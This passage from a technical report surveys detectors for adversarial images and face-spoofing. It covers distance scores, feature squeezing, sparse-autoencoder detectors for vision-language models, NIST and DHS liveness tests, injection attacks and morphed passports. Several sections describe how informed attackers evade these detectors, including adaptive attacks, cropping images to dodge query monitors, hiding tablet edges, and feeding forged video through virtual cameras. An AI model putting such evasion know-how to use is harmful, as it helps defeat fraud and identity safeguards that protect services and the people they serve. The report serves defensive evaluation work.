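where z is the image's list of features, μ is the average list for clean images, and Σ is the covariance matrix, which records how much each feature varies and which features rise and fall together. Suppose there are two features, each with a standard deviation of 1 and with a correlation of 0.9. One image is 1 above average on both, and another is 1 above on the first and 1 below on the second. Both are 1.41 from the average in a straight line. The first has a Mahalanobis distance of only 1.03, because the features usually rise together, while the second has one of 4.47.

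The designer estimates the mean μ and covariance matrix Σ once from clean images, often with a separate μ for each class, and picks a distance threshold that few clean images exceed. Estimating Σ requires many clean images because, with 512 features, it has 131,328 distinct entries, and errors in them can badly distort the distance.

Other detectors skip the covariance matrix and look at an image's nearest neighbours in a reference set of clean images. The simplest uses the average distance to the k nearest. Kernel density estimation measures how crowded the area around the image is, and treats a sparse area as suspicious. Local intrinsic dimensionality (LID) uses the pattern of distances instead:

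$$\mathrm{LID}=\left(-\frac{1}{k}\sum_{j=1}^{k}\ln\frac{r_j}{r_{\max}}\right)^{-1},$$

where r_j is the distance to the j-th neighbour and r_max is the largest of these distances. Neighbours at distances of 1, 2 and 4 give an LID of 1.4, while neighbours at 3, 3.5 and 4 give 7.1. A high value means that the neighbours are all about equally far away, as they might be for an image that has left the region where clean images cluster.

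These scores take very little time to compute. *Detecting Adversarial Images through Response Profiles of Vision-Language Models* (Vashagh and Razavi-Far, 2026) reports that two of them took 6.0 to 6.2 milliseconds per image on a data-centre graphics card, including the time to run the main network, compared with 5.8 to 5.9 for a score based only on the network's confidence. But an attacker who knows which score is used can look for an image that gets the wrong label and still has ordinary features.

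### Agreement with a simplified copy

Xu, Evans and Qi proposed feature squeezing in 2018. A detector using this method classifies an image and a simplified copy of it, then compares the two sets of probabilities. It might make the copy by smoothing neighbouring pixels or using fewer brightness levels.

Squeezing an image from 256 levels to 8 leaves the levels about 36 apart. A pixel value that an attacker has changed by 4 has roughly an 89% chance of still rounding to the same level. The other 11% of the time it moves a full level, so squeezing scrambles the attacker's pattern more than it erases it.

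Suppose that a classifier gives three classes the probabilities (0.90, 0.08, 0.02) for the original and (0.30, 0.65, 0.05) for the simplified copy. The total difference is

$$|0.90-0.30|+|0.08-0.65|+|0.02-0.05|=1.20,$$

out of a possible 2. The designer sets the limit by running the same comparison on clean images. If 95% of them differ by less than 0.40, a limit of 0.40 gives a false positive rate of 5%, and the detector flags the image with a difference of 1.20.

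The method assumes that simplifying an image changes the classifier's label if the image was attacked but not if it is clean. Clean images can break this assumption when the answer depends on fine detail, such as a hairline fracture in an X-ray. Attacked images break it if the attacker makes the simplified copy fool the classifier too, and a bold sticker may still work after simplification. For example, if the class probabilities are (0.10, 0.85, 0.05) before simplification and (0.12, 0.82, 0.06) after, they differ by a total of only 0.06, so the image passes even if the second class is wrong. Each simplified copy needs another run of the classifier, so using two roughly triples the computation.

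### Reconstruction by a generative model

A generative model learns to produce images like those in its training data. A detector can use such a model to rebuild an image and then measure how much the result differs from the input. This method assumes that the model has learned what ordinary images look like and won't reproduce an attacker's alteration.

*Sparse Autoencoders as Plug-and-Play Firewalls for Adversarial Attack Detection in VLMs* (2026) describes MirrorCheck, a detector that Fares and colleagues proposed in 2024 for models that describe pictures in words. The model writes a caption, an image generator makes a new picture from the caption, and a separate network compares the new picture with the original. If an attack makes the model describe a cat as a bus, the generator makes a picture of a bus, and the mismatch with the original reveals the attack.

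This approach fails if the attack also fools the network that compares the pictures. A caption also leaves out most of a picture, so the new picture of a crowded street may look quite different from an unaltered original. The generator typically runs a large network many times to generate one picture, which makes this one of the most computationally intensive approaches.

Simpler reconstruction may leave too little difference between clean and attacked images to measure. In the same paper, rebuilding a model's internal features instead of the picture produced almost the same error for both. A more elaborate generator is not necessarily safer. Zhou, Tian and colleagues (2026) point out in *USAD* that a detector based on diffusion models, a common kind of image generator, is vulnerable to attacks that also use diffusion models.

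### Patches

A patch attack changes a small area as much as the attacker likes and leaves the rest of the image alone. A detector can cover one part of the image at a time with a grey square and see whether the label changes. If the label changes only when one small area is covered, that area may hold a patch.

For an image 224 pixels wide and high, a square 64 pixels wide that moves 32 pixels at a time has 36 positions. Any patch up to 33 pixels wide and high fits completely under the square in at least one of them. Testing every position takes 36 extra runs of the classifier. A detector that needs less computation can look for a small area that causes unusually strong activity inside the network, or use a second network trained to find patches, though this again depends on the patches used in training.

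A detector that covers parts of an image with a square and flags the image if the label changes will raise false alarms on clean pictures whose label depends on a small area. Such pictures are common. In a photograph of a distant dog in a large field, for example, covering the dog changes the label. An attacker can evade the detector with a patch too large for the square to cover, or with two patches that each work without the other.

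### Repeated queries

A black-box attacker searches for a weakness by sending many near-copies of an image. Each copy may not look suspicious on its own, but a customer rarely has an honest reason to send hundreds of them. A query monitor stores a short fingerprint of each image, calculated so that similar images have similar fingerprints, and counts how many recent images from the same account nearly match the new one.

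A monitor mostly needs storage and computation for searching. A service that receives a million images a day and keeps a 64-byte fingerprint of each for 30 days needs about 2 gigabytes of storage. Unlike the other methods, a monitor can stop an attack before the attacker has found an image that works.

Like a query limit, fingerprint matching works only against an attacker who learns from the service's answers and uses few accounts. Attackers can also crop and rotate the images until the fingerprints no longer match. Honest users cause false alarms when they retake a selfie several times or send consecutive frames of a video.

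### Designs from 2025 and 2026

Much recent work uses vision-language models, which convert pictures and text into lists of numbers called embeddings, so that a picture's embedding is close to the embedding of text that describes it. CLIP, one of the best known, can label a photograph by finding which of several phrases, such as "a photo of a dog", has the closest embedding.

*GeoDetect* (Hasanebrahimi, Huang and colleagues, 2026) applies the distance scores described above to these embeddings, comparing each image with a random batch of 64 or 128 clean ones. In the main tests, attacks could change each pixel value by up to 8/255. With one version of CLIP, all four scores had AUCs between 96.6% and 100% on five datasets, including CIFAR-10 and ImageNet.

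The scores did much worse on ALBEF, a model that merges picture and text in an additional network. When the attack targeted the merged result, the AUC of the nearest-neighbour score on ImageNet fell from 98.6% to 51.9%. A detector set to catch 95% of these attacks would also have flagged 94% of clean images. This is probably because the score is computed only from the picture's embedding, before the model merges it with the text.

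Vashagh and Razavi-Far's detector compares an image with 70 general phrases about subjects such as animals, vehicles and food, and computes 43 numbers from the similarities. Some of these numbers measure how the similarities are spread over seven categories, and others measure whether related phrases get related scores. The detector also slightly shifts the image, blurs it or changes its contrast, and measures how much the similarities change, much as in feature squeezing. A small network turns the 43 numbers into a score.

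In tests on CIFAR-10 against PGD, the step-by-step attack commonly used in adversarial training, the category measurements caught 74% of attacked images at a false positive rate of 5%. Adding the measurements from shifted and blurred copies raised this to 88%, and the full design caught 93%. The full detector takes about 30 milliseconds per image, or 13 without the copies.

A sparse autoencoder is a small network that re-expresses another network's internal activity as a large set of features, only a few of which are active at a time. *Sparse Autoencoders as Plug-and-Play Firewalls for Adversarial Attack Detection in VLMs* adds one to Qwen2.5-VL, a vision-language model, with 32,768 features of which 64 are active at once. The resulting detector, SAEgis, works as follows:

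1. Run 800 clean and 100 attacked images through the model, and select the 256 features whose activity rises most under attack.
2. Count how many of the selected features each image in a separate clean set activates, and set a limit that 2% of them exceed.
3. Flag any new image that exceeds the limit.

The best version averages the counts from three layers. On two collections of everyday pictures and one of medical images, it caught 91% to 100% of attacks when tested on the same kind of image and attack used to set it up. Each test had only 100 clean and 100 attacked images, so differences of a few percentage points mean little.

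*FeatureLens* (Yang, Liu and colleagues, 2025) detects altered images using 51 statistics computed from the image itself. Of these, 39 describe how brightness changes between neighbouring pixels, nine describe the balance of coarse and fine detail, and the rest cover edges, texture and distance from a set of normal images. A classifier with 1,000 to 30,000 parameters then decides whether the image has been altered. It was correct on about 98% to nearly 100% of images when it had trained on the same attack it was tested on. The method takes little compute and needs no access to the main classifier. But a different camera or heavier compression also changes these statistics, so a designer should expect to recalibrate the detector for each source of images.

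A detector that reads a classifier's internal features can stop working when a company replaces the classifier. Vashagh and Razavi-Far (2026), in *GraphRectify*, found that reusing an old detector directly gave an average AUC of 29.9%, worse than guessing. GraphRectify keeps the core of the old detector and trains an adapter that converts the new classifier's features into a form the old detector can use. The old classifier's features for the same image guide the adapter.

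This raised the average AUC to 87.7% on three datasets, compared with 84.0% for a new detector trained from scratch. With only 1% of the training data, the detector trained from scratch did better, with 78.9% against 76.4%. GraphRectify also has to keep the old classifier running alongside the new one, which is a lot of overhead for an average gain of less than four points. The gain was larger, about seven points, when the new classifier had a very different design from the old one.

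USAD, the detector by Zhou and colleagues, judges a batch of images together by comparing it with a reference set of clean images. It compares how widely the classifier's features spread out and how they change when random noise is added to each image. To test whether the differences could be due to chance, USAD pools the two sets, repeatedly splits the pool at random, and recalculates the differences after each split. It flags the batch if the original result is larger than 95% of the random ones.

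This limits false alarms to 5% of clean batches without assuming anything about the attack, provided that clean batches are random samples from the same source as the reference set. A batch of selfies from one phone would not meet this condition. The noise test also requires running the classifier several times on each image.

### Unseen attacks and informed attackers

The table shows how well these detectors performed against attacks they were not trained on and against attackers who knew how the detectors worked. The rows use different measures, so they can't be ranked against each other.

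| Detector | Unseen attacks | Attacker who knew about the detector |
|---|---|---|
| GeoDetect | Held up against a newer attack, SGA, according to its developers | AUC of 50–74% with nearest neighbours, 32–95% with LID |
| Response profiles | AUC of 90–99.8% after training only on PGD | Average AUC of 79% on CIFAR-10 and 84% on STL-10 |
| SAEgis, three layers | Caught 90–99% of attacks | No test |
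| FeatureLens | Accuracy of 86–99.6% | No test |
| GraphRectify | Trained only on PGD and tested on four attacks, all by informed attackers | AUC of 84–91%, depending on the attack |
| USAD | Detected nearly all batches of 50 attacked images at 4/255 or more | Detected 82% of batches of 10 and 99.8% of batches of 20 |

Detectors generally do well on attacks they weren't trained on, but most of these attacks are closely related to the ones used in training. FGSM takes one step along the gradient and PGD takes several, so learning to recognise one helps a detector recognise the other. The FeatureLens results also call for some caution, because Yang and colleagues say they used DAmageNet, a set of ready-made attacked images, only for testing, but their results include detectors trained on it.

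SAEgis shows how much the choice of layer can matter. The researchers selected its features using an older attack and tested it on a newer one called M-Attack. On one set of everyday pictures, a detector using a late layer caught 35% of the attacks, one using the first layer caught 91%, and one using three layers caught 99%. They attribute the difference to early layers responding to fine pixel patterns that many attacks share, and later layers reflecting broader changes that differ between attacks.

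The model's confidence in its top label is a much simpler score that sometimes works as well. Vashagh and Razavi-Far compared it with their response profiles and found it unreliable, with an AUC of only 58% in one test on STL-10. But it did better than their detector in some tests on Tiny-ImageNet, with 97% against 91% in one case. It is worth trying first because it takes almost no extra computation.

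Attackers who knew about the detector did far more damage. In one test by Hasanebrahimi and colleagues, the AUC of the LID score fell from 99.4% to 31.6%, so the attacked images looked more ordinary than the clean ones. This is hard to reconcile with their claim that GeoDetect "remains robust" against such attackers. Their proof that attacked images lie farther from clean ones assumes that the attack pushes the embedding well outside the region that clean images occupy, which an informed attacker will try to avoid. When Vashagh and Razavi-Far tested the same kinds of score against informed attackers, the average AUCs were between 65% and 75%.

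LID stayed above 70% in 18 of the 20 tests, but some of these attacks may have been weak. In one comparison on ALBEF, its AUC rose from 74% against the ordinary attack to 90% against the informed one. An informed attacker can always use the ordinary attack, so extra knowledge should never make the attack less effective. The two tests used different batch sizes, which may explain some of the difference.

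USAD resisted informed attackers much better with both of its tests than with either one alone. Its test of spread detected every batch of ten ordinary PGD attacks, but only 19% of batches from an attacker who targeted that test. The two tests together detected 82% of batches from an attacker who targeted both.

Those batches contained nothing but attacks. When 80% of the images in a batch of 50 were clean, USAD raised the alarm only 35% of the time. In the earlier fraud example, one image in 10,000 was an attack, so a batch of 50 would hardly ever contain more than one, and USAD would probably miss it. A service that receives a million images a day would check 20,000 batches, and a 5% false alarm rate would produce about 1,000 false alarms a day. USAD is better suited to detecting many attacks at once, or to checking training data from an outside supplier, than to finding one forged application.

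### Manipulated images and unfamiliar ones

An unfamiliar, or "out-of-distribution", image is unlike the images a classifier trained on. An example is a chest X-ray sent to software that names dog breeds. Such an image corresponds to the novelty that Hendrickx and colleagues give as a reason to decline an image, and it can be unfamiliar without anyone having altered it. A manipulated image usually starts as a familiar one, and the attacker changes it as little as possible.

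Tools for detecting unfamiliar images are often bad at detecting attacked ones, and vice versa. Maximum concept matching (MCM) detects unfamiliar images by using a vision-language model to compare an image with every label. It turns the similarities into probabilities and flags the image if the top probability is low. For example, an X-ray should match no breed of dog well. But an attack pushes an image towards a wrong label, so the top probability can be high. In tests by Hasanebrahimi and colleagues on one version of CLIP, MCM's AUC for attacked images ranged from 41% to 96%. An AUC below 50% means that MCM tended to rate attacked images as more familiar than clean ones.

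Detectors also make the opposite mistake and flag clean images. The sparse autoencoder paper includes a simple detector that compares a model's internal activity with its averages for clean and attacked images. When the researchers set it up on medical images and tested it on everyday pictures, it flagged all 100 clean pictures in two of the tests. SAEgis did better after the same switch, but its three-layer version still flagged between 2% and 22% of clean images with a threshold meant to flag 2%. Zhou and colleagues likewise accept that a harmless change in the mix of images can trigger USAD.

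Distance scores seem suited to detecting both unfamiliar images and attacks, and Lee and colleagues proposed the Mahalanobis score for both in 2018. But a large distance could come from either a new camera or an attack, and the score can't distinguish them. The score is also less dependable for attacks than for unfamiliar images, because an attacker can deliberately keep the distance small.

Unfamiliar images are probably far more common than attacks in most services. In the study by Apruzzese and colleagues, most of the pages that confused the phishing detector were simply unlike its training data. Suppose 1% of a service's images are unfamiliar and 0.01% are attacks, and a detector flags half of the unfamiliar images and 80% of the attacks. Out of a million images, it flags 5,000 unfamiliar ones and 80 attacks, or more than 60 honest users for each attacker, before counting false alarms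 on ordinary images. It is reasonable to ask a flagged user for another photograph, but to lock the account only if there is other evidence of manipulation.

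## Detecting masks, replayed faces and injected video

The detectors in the previous section mostly look for small changes to pixels, but people who attack face systems rarely need such changes. They show the camera a photograph, mask or screen, which is a presentation attack, or they bypass the camera and feed forged images into the software, which is an injection attack. They can use a deepfake, a computer-made video of a real person's face, in either attack, by playing it on a tablet in front of a phone or by sending it through software that imitates a camera. A third method is to get a blended picture of two people into a genuine passport.

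### Why attackers rarely alter pixels

An attacker in front of somebody else's camera can't rely on faint alterations and would need a bold pattern designed for the target system, like the printed eyeglass frames described earlier. A photograph of the victim needs no design work because face recognition software already matches pictures of the same person. A portrait from social media will probably pass unless another component checks that the face is live.

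An attacker who injects video controls every pixel but has little use for faint alterations, because a good forgery of the victim's face already matches. Such alterations could help a forgery get past a forgery detector, which is also an image classifier.

Known cases fit this reasoning. The Chinese tax-invoice fraudsters used moving pictures of the right faces, and the search of the AI Incident Database described earlier found no cases of harm from adversarial examples. RAND, an American research institute, judged in a study of military AI that simpler techniques were more practical and effective than adversarial attacks.

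There seems to be no independent count of attacks by type, so it is hard to say which of the simpler attacks are most common. ID Tech's *New standard introduced for assessing biometric injection attacks* says many identity-checking companies report a rise in injection attacks, but those companies also sell the defences. Biometric Update's *EAB previews biometric injection attack detection standardization developments* cites a forecast of more than 4 billion injection attacks by 2028, from a market report that Biometric Update co-produced.

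### Signs of a live face

Passive presentation attack detection analyses a picture or video without asking the user to do anything, while active detection gives the user a task, such as turning their head. Most systems rely on some combination of four signals.

The first sign of a printed or replayed face is its texture. Printers form pictures from dots of ink, and screens form them from a grid of coloured points. When a camera photographs a screen, the screen's grid and the sensor's grid can combine to produce wavy bands. A neural network can learn to recognise these traces, but they get fainter as printers and screens improve.

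Measuring depth can expose flat copies of a face. Some phones do this by timing how long a pulse of light takes to return. The tip of the nose is perhaps 10 centimetres closer to the camera than the ears, so its reflection arrives about 0.7 billionths of a second sooner. With an ordinary camera, software can detect depth by comparing frames as the phone moves, because the nose of a real face shifts more in the image than the ears do. A mask also has depth, so these checks do little to detect one.

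Skin also reflects light differently from paper, glass or silicone. Phone screens give off almost no near-infrared light, so a face on a screen looks dark to a near-infrared camera. Another method flashes colours from the user's phone and checks that the face reflects them in the right order. Six flashes in four possible colours give 4⁶, or 4,096, sequences, so a video recorded earlier is unlikely to show the right one. Skin also changes colour very slightly with each heartbeat, and a thick mask hides this.

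A prompt to blink or turn defeats a still photograph and most prerecorded videos. It is less effective against a person in a flexible mask, who can turn when asked, or against face-swapping software that copies the attacker's movements in real time.

Attackers keep devising new kinds of fakes. The biometrics researcher Sébastien Marcel includes video projected onto a surface and a face printed on a T-shirt. Some organisations cannot use all four signals to detect them. A passport office that receives a photograph from a shop has no depth sensor and nobody to prompt, so it can only analyse the picture.

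### Measuring misses and refusals

The international standard ISO/IEC 30107-3 defines the usual measures of detector error. The attack presentation classification error rate (APCER) is the false negative rate, the share of attacks that the detector classifies as genuine. The bona fide presentation classification error rate (BPCER) is the false positive rate, the share of genuine presentations that it classifies as attacks.

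IAPAR covers the whole system. To get in, an impostor has to pass the detector and also match the victim, so

$$\mathrm{IAPAR}=\mathrm{APCER}\times\Pr\{\text{match}\mid\text{the detector passes the attack}\}.$$

If a detector passes 20% of masks (the APCER) but only 35% of those match their victims, the IAPAR is 7%. A buyer who sees only the APCER may therefore overestimate the danger from crude masks. For good photographs, which nearly always match, the two rates are almost the same.

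Testers also have to decide how to count cases where a system gives no answer. The US Department of Homeland Security (DHS) counts them as errors for genuine users but not for attacks. A product that never answered would then have an APCER of 0% and a BPCER of 100%, so neither rate means much without the other.

Testers report the APCER separately for each type of attack because an average depends on the mix of attacks they chose. Adding a thousand easily detected photographs to a test would lower the average without making the system safer. Attackers choose their own mix, so the APCER for the worst type is usually the best guide to the risk. But a weakness to printed photographs may be more dangerous than a somewhat greater weakness to custom silicone masks, because anybody can print a photograph for pennies.

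### NIST's test of 82 algorithms

*Face Analysis Technology Evaluation (FATE) Part 10* (Ngan, Grother and Hom, 2023) tested passive software from 45 developers on about 20,000 attack presentations and 21,000 genuine ones. The table covers still pictures of people trying to pass as somebody else. Each rate is from the algorithm that did best on that attack.

| Attack | Pictures | Attacks missed when 1% of genuine pictures are refused | Genuine pictures refused when 1% of attacks are missed |
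|---|---|---|---|
| Photo on paper or tablet, edges visible | 1,417 | 0% | 0.01% |
| The same, zoomed in | 1,417 | 0.5% | 0.6% |
| Flexible silicone mask | 207 | 0% | 0.03% |
| Undisclosed type 7 | 4,573 | 1.2% | 1.2% |
| Undisclosed type 1 | 1,119 | 7% | 6.9% |
| Undisclosed type 4 | 619 | 13% | 20% |

Pooling all six rows would give a miss rate of about 2.4% at the 1% setting, which would hide the 13%. No single algorithm was best on every attack, so a real product would do worse than the table shows. By the rule of three, zero misses in 207 pictures of silicone masks is consistent with a true miss rate of up to about 1.4%.

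NIST named only the attacks that several developers could detect well, partly to discourage developers from tuning their software to particular fakes. All the attack methods were already public, so developers could have prepared for them, but some still defeated every algorithm fairly often.

The zoomed pictures suggest that some detectors relied on the edge of the tablet or the hands holding it. When these were out of view, errors rose for every algorithm, steeply for some. An attacker can hide the edges just by moving the tablet closer to the camera.

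NIST tested evasion separately, because a person hiding from a watchlist wants to avoid a match. Evasion was harder to detect than impersonation. For undisclosed attack type 4, the best algorithm missed 62% of evasion attacks when it refused 1% of genuine pictures, compared with 13% in the impersonation test. A different algorithm missed only 1% of evasion attacks, but it refused 19% of genuine pictures.

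Ngan and colleagues also summed the scores of four of the more accurate algorithms. The combination beat the best single algorithm on every type of impersonation attack, presumably because the four made different mistakes. An organisation could do the same by buying several detectors, at a higher cost. Some algorithms did better with video than with a single picture, while others did about as well with either.

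### The Homeland Security tests

In its 2024 Remote Identity Validation Technology Demonstration (RIVTD), DHS tested six active and 15 passive commercial systems for remote identity checks, using about 660 volunteers and more than 1,200 attacks. Volunteers used the active systems in person, while the passive ones processed pictures taken beforehand. According to Biometric Update's *Idemia liveness detection tops DHS evaluation*, DHS wanted both error rates below 3% and also recorded each system's worst result across phones and types of attack.

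According to Biometric Update's *Understanding the results of DHS S&T’s RIVTD biometrics assessment*, two active and two passive systems stopped every attack. One system missed 88% of attacks with screens and printouts, although the median miss rate was 2%. DHS tested each active system on two phones, and 10 of the 12 combinations met the limit for class A, the simplest attacks, but only six did for the more elaborate attacks in classes B and C.

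No active system met the 3% limit for refusing genuine users. They accepted between 41% and 94% of genuine users, with a median of 85%. Active systems refused 9% of people aged 18 to 45 and 20% of those aged 46 and over. The median passive system refused no genuine users, but the worst accepted only 62%.

A follow-up in 2025, the Remote Identity Validation Rally (RIVR), tested six active and 12 passive systems. Biometric Update's *RIVR results show biometric liveness detection effectiveness highly variable* reports that three active systems met the limit for missed attacks, but only two met the limit for refusals. Eight passive systems met the limit for refusals, but only one, from Paravision, met the limit for missed attacks. It refused under 0.5% of genuine users and missed 1.7% of attacks. It is hard to tell whether passive systems had got worse since RIVTD, because the entrants and limits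 differed.

DHS withheld the companies' names, but some have identified themselves. Idemia's active system refused 4.8% of genuine users and missed 3.3% of attacks. Another active system missed no attacks but refused about 6% of genuine users. It must be Identy.io's, since the company says in *Identy.io achieves zero attack acceptance in DHS RIVR face liveness evaluation* (2026) that it was the only entrant to let no attack through.

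The choice between those two systems depends on how common attacks are. If 10 of 100,000 applicants are attackers and every missed attack succeeds, Identy.io's system would refuse about 1,200 more honest people than Idemia's and stop, on average, a third of one additional attack. If each refusal costs $2 in staff time, as in the earlier fraud example, the stricter system is worth it when a successful attack costs more than about $7,300. Counting the honest applicants who give up would raise that figure considerably.

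A system that stops the hardest attacks can still miss easier ones. Biometric Update's *Aware active and passive liveness tested in RIVR’s biometric PAD track* reports that Aware's passive system blocked every attack in class C, the hardest class. But Paravision's was the only passive system to meet the overall limit, so Aware's must have accepted too many of the simpler fakes.

Refusals also add up over a complete identity check, which includes reading a document and comparing faces. *A large-scale study of performance and equity of commercial remote identity verification* (2024) found that even the best service had an error rate above 10%, and the study did not test fraud detection.

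### Dim rooms and different phones

Howard, Plesh and colleagues (2026), in *Robustness of Presentation Attack Detection in Remote Identity Validation Scenarios*, looked at why systems refuse genuine users. They photographed 634 volunteers with three phones and ran the pictures through nine commercial passive systems, whose makers had set them to refuse about 1% of genuine users. In office light, with staff guiding the volunteers, seven of the nine refused fewer than 3% on every phone. Four stayed below 3% when an app took the pictures automatically, and only one did in dim light.

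The failures depended heavily on the combination of system, phone and setting. One system refused almost nobody in office light, but in dim light it refused 66% of people on an iPhone 14, 38% on a Google Pixel 7 and 4% on a Samsung Galaxy S22. Another did fairly well in dim light but refused 5% to 21% of people when the app took the pictures.

Howard and colleagues estimate from a statistical model that a typical system refuses 1.4% of genuine users in office light, 2.8% with the app and 5.4% in dim light. The app may not be the only cause of the 2.8% figure, because the lighting in that part of the test was also a warmer colour. The researchers did not measure missed attacks, but they warn that a company with a fragile detector may loosen its threshold to satisfy customers in dark rooms, which makes attacks easier in every setting. Asking the user to turn on a light would be a better first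 response.

### Ten tries

An attacker can usually try more than once. As calculated earlier, ten independent presentation attacks at an IAPAR of 7%, the limit in NIST's rules, have about a 52% chance of at least one success. Ten independent tries with the attacker's own face, at an FMR of 1 in 10,000, have a chance of 1 − 0.9999¹⁰, or about 0.1%, so the presentation attacks are over 500 times as likely to succeed.

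Real attempts are not independent, which can make either figure too high or too low. If 7% of photographs always work and the rest never do, showing the same photograph ten times gives only a 7% chance of success, and reaching 52% takes ten different photographs. In the earlier example of a device that always accepts one of 14 types of fake, the average is also 7%, but an attacker who tries ten of the types has a 71% chance of including the one that works. A separate limit for each type, like the FIDO Alliance's, prevents this only for the types tested.

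The 0.1% success rate per try has similar problems. At that rate, an attacker who made ten independent tries would have about a 1% chance of succeeding. An attacker's face hardly changes between tries, however, so ten attempts against one victim may be little better than one. But attackers can also choose victims who resemble them. In the RIVTD face-matching test, impostors of the same demographic group as the victim succeeded ten times as often as random ones.

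Retrying doesn't let every genuine user through either. If a system refuses genuine users 15% of the time and their attempts are independent, only 0.3% will fail three times in a row. But someone with the wrong phone in a dark room may fail every time. RIVTD found that the rate of missed attacks also varied with the phone, so an attacker can choose the phone on which the detector misses the most.

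### Why injection needs another defence

An injected video can lack all the traces of paper, screens or masks that presentation attack detection depends on, because the file can be a real recording of the victim or a forgery that was never filmed. Face-swapping software may also let an attacker respond to the system's prompts. A system that detects every mask in laboratory tests can therefore still accept a forged video.

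ISO/IEC's *Biometric data injection attack detection* (2025), a working draft of an international standard, distinguishes the instrument of an injection attack, which is the false picture or video, such as a deepfake, from the method used to get it into the system. An attacker might install a virtual camera, a program that a computer treats as a webcam, or run the app on an emulator, which imitates a phone. The attacker could also intercept the app's request for a picture and supply a false one. The draft treats each combination of method and kind of instrument as a separate attack type, so five methods and six kinds of instrument would give 30 types.

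Defences against the instrument analyse the images for signs of forgery. Defences against the method check where the images came from, and the strongest of them is to authenticate the camera:

1. The service sends the phone a random number that it will use only once.
2. A protected chip attached to the camera signs the picture together with that number, using a secret key that never leaves the chip.
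3. The service checks the signature and accepts only pictures from a camera whose maker vouches for the key.

An attacker without the key can't sign a forged picture, and an old signed picture contains the wrong number. But the attacker can still point a genuine camera at a screen. That picture will have a valid signature, so a service also needs presentation attack detection to catch it.

Few services can rely on signed pictures today. Experts at the European Association for Biometrics told Biometric Update that authentication in the camera's own software is technically possible but unlikely to become mandatory soon, and that many consumer cameras are unprotected. A service can instead look for known virtual cameras, check whether somebody has modified its app, or compare the video with readings from the phone's motion sensor. An attacker who fully controls the phone may be able to fake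 the results of all these checks.

The same experts warn that injection is much easier to repeat on a large scale. If 1% of attempts succeed, a person who holds up 30 photographs a day gets in about once every three days, while a program that submits 10,000 videos a day gets in about 100 times each day. A success rate that would be tolerable for masks can be disastrous for injection unless the service also limits how many applications it accepts.

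### Standards for injection tests

Europe has the most advanced standard. CEN published *Biometric data injection attack detection* (CEN/TS 18099) in November 2024. It covers tests of how well a system detects injection and whether it still accepts genuine users. In July 2026, Biometric Update called it the only formal specification in use for proving resistance to injection attacks.

The Swedish edition, SIS's *Biometric data injection attack detection* (2026), excludes tests of presentation attacks, according to its catalogue entry. ISO/IEC 30107 covers those, so a buyer needs evidence under both. The Swedish edition also excludes evaluation of cryptographic mechanisms such as secure chips. A product that authenticates its camera therefore needs a separate security evaluation of its most important part, the camera authentication.

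Work on a worldwide standard, ISO/IEC 25456, started from the European text after a vote that closed in December 2024, according to Biometric Update's *ISO biometric injection attack detection standard on the way*. The standard was still in development in July 2026. It will probably grade attacks by difficulty, and its drafters are discussing a minimum list of attack methods for laboratories to use. Without such a list, two laboratories could test very different attacks and both report that a product passed.

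### Blended passport photographs

A morph is a blend of two people's faces, made by software that lines up the eyes, noses and mouths in two portraits and averages their shapes and colours. It can look enough like both people for face recognition to match it with either. An accomplice with a clean record submits the morph with a passport application, and the authorities issue a genuine passport. A wanted person can then use that passport at a border gate with their own live face. The only false picture is the one in the passport, so there is no mask or injected video to detect at the gate.

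NIST distinguishes single-image detection from differential detection. A passport office receiving a new application usually has only the suspect photograph, so it needs single-image detection, which looks for traces of blending such as odd textures around the eyes or lips. A border officer can also photograph the traveller live, which allows differential detection. Software checks the two pictures for differences that age or lighting wouldn't explain, such as facial proportions partway towards somebody else's.

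Single-image detectors can be accurate when they have been trained on morphs from the program that made the image, but CADE's *NIST issues guidelines to detect fake face photos and prevent identity fraud* notes that accuracy drops sharply with unfamiliar programs. Detectors trained on particular adversarial attacks had the same weakness. The second photograph helps, but doesn't solve the problem. In Biometric Update's *NIST sees biometrics developers closing in on operational morph detection*, Mei Ngan of NIST says that one of the leading differential detectors would catch about 72% of morphs while flagging one genuine photograph in 100.

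If 100 out of a million travellers carried morphed passports, the detector would flag 72 of them along with about 10,000 honest travellers, so only one alert in 140 would be correct. Ngan suggests running detectors in the background for now and investigating the flagged cases afterwards. NIST's (2025) guidelines for passport and border agencies include advice on what to do after an alert. NIST is also testing "demorphing" software, which tries to recover the original faces from a morph (*FATE MORPH*). A recovered face could help investigators find the accomplice.

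A passport office can largely prevent the fraud by photographing applicants itself, so they cannot submit a morph. This does not remove morphs from passports it has already issued, which may remain valid for up to ten years.

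## Testing a detector and setting its alarm threshold

NIST's figure for morph detection, 72% of morphs caught with one genuine photograph in 100 flagged, is useful because it gives both rates at the same threshold. A company testing its own detector needs the same pair of numbers, and it needs them for attackers who know how the detector works. The test has five steps:

1. Decide how many false alarms the service can handle.
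2. Set the threshold on clean images so that it produces no more than that.
3. Keep the threshold fixed and count how many attacks the detector catches, using kinds of attack that it did not train on.
4. Have skilled people attack the classifier and the detector together, with full knowledge of both.
5. Report how often the whole system fails, counting wrong labels, false alarms and missed attacks.

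A tester who looks at the attack results before setting the threshold can pick one that flatters the detector.

### How many false alarms to accept

Suppose that attackers have altered 100 of the million images a service receives, and that a detector catches 90% of attacks and flags 2% of clean images. It raises 90 true alarms and 0.02 × 999,900 = 19,998 false ones, so about one alarm in 223 is true. If p is the share of images that attackers have altered, d the detection rate and f the false positive rate, the share of alarms that are true is

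$$\frac{p\,d}{p\,d+(1-p)\,f}.$$

Catching more attacks hardly changes this. Even if the detector caught all 100, only one alarm in 201 would be true. Cutting the false positive rate to 0.2% instead would raise that to one in 23. As with the police watchlist, the false positive rate would have to fall to about 0.009% for half the alarms to be true.

*The Base-Rate Fallacy and the Difficulty of Intrusion Detection* (Axelsson, 2000) made this argument about software that detects break-ins on computer networks, and concluded that the false alarm rate is the limiting factor in its performance. Suppose a network produces a million log records a day, and two break-ins leave ten records each. With a false positive rate of 1 in 1,000, software that flags all 20 of those records also raises about 1,000 false alarms. At 1 in 100,000, it raises about ten. *Intrusion Detection*, a university lecture,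 adds that people may ignore or disable a system with frequent false alarms.

Staff time often determines how many alarms a company can accept. If a reviewer needs a minute per image and works eight hours a day, 20,088 alarms a day would take 42 reviewers. A company with five reviewers can handle 2,400 alarms a day, which means a false positive rate of about 0.24%. It then needs to know how many attacks the detector catches at that setting, and the supplier's brochure may not include that figure.

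### Setting the threshold

The tester should set the threshold using clean images that were not used to train the detector. With 10,000 such images and a maximum false-alarm rate of 2%, the tester ranks their scores and sets the threshold so that only the 200 highest exceed it. The tester then checks the false-alarm rate on a second set of clean images.

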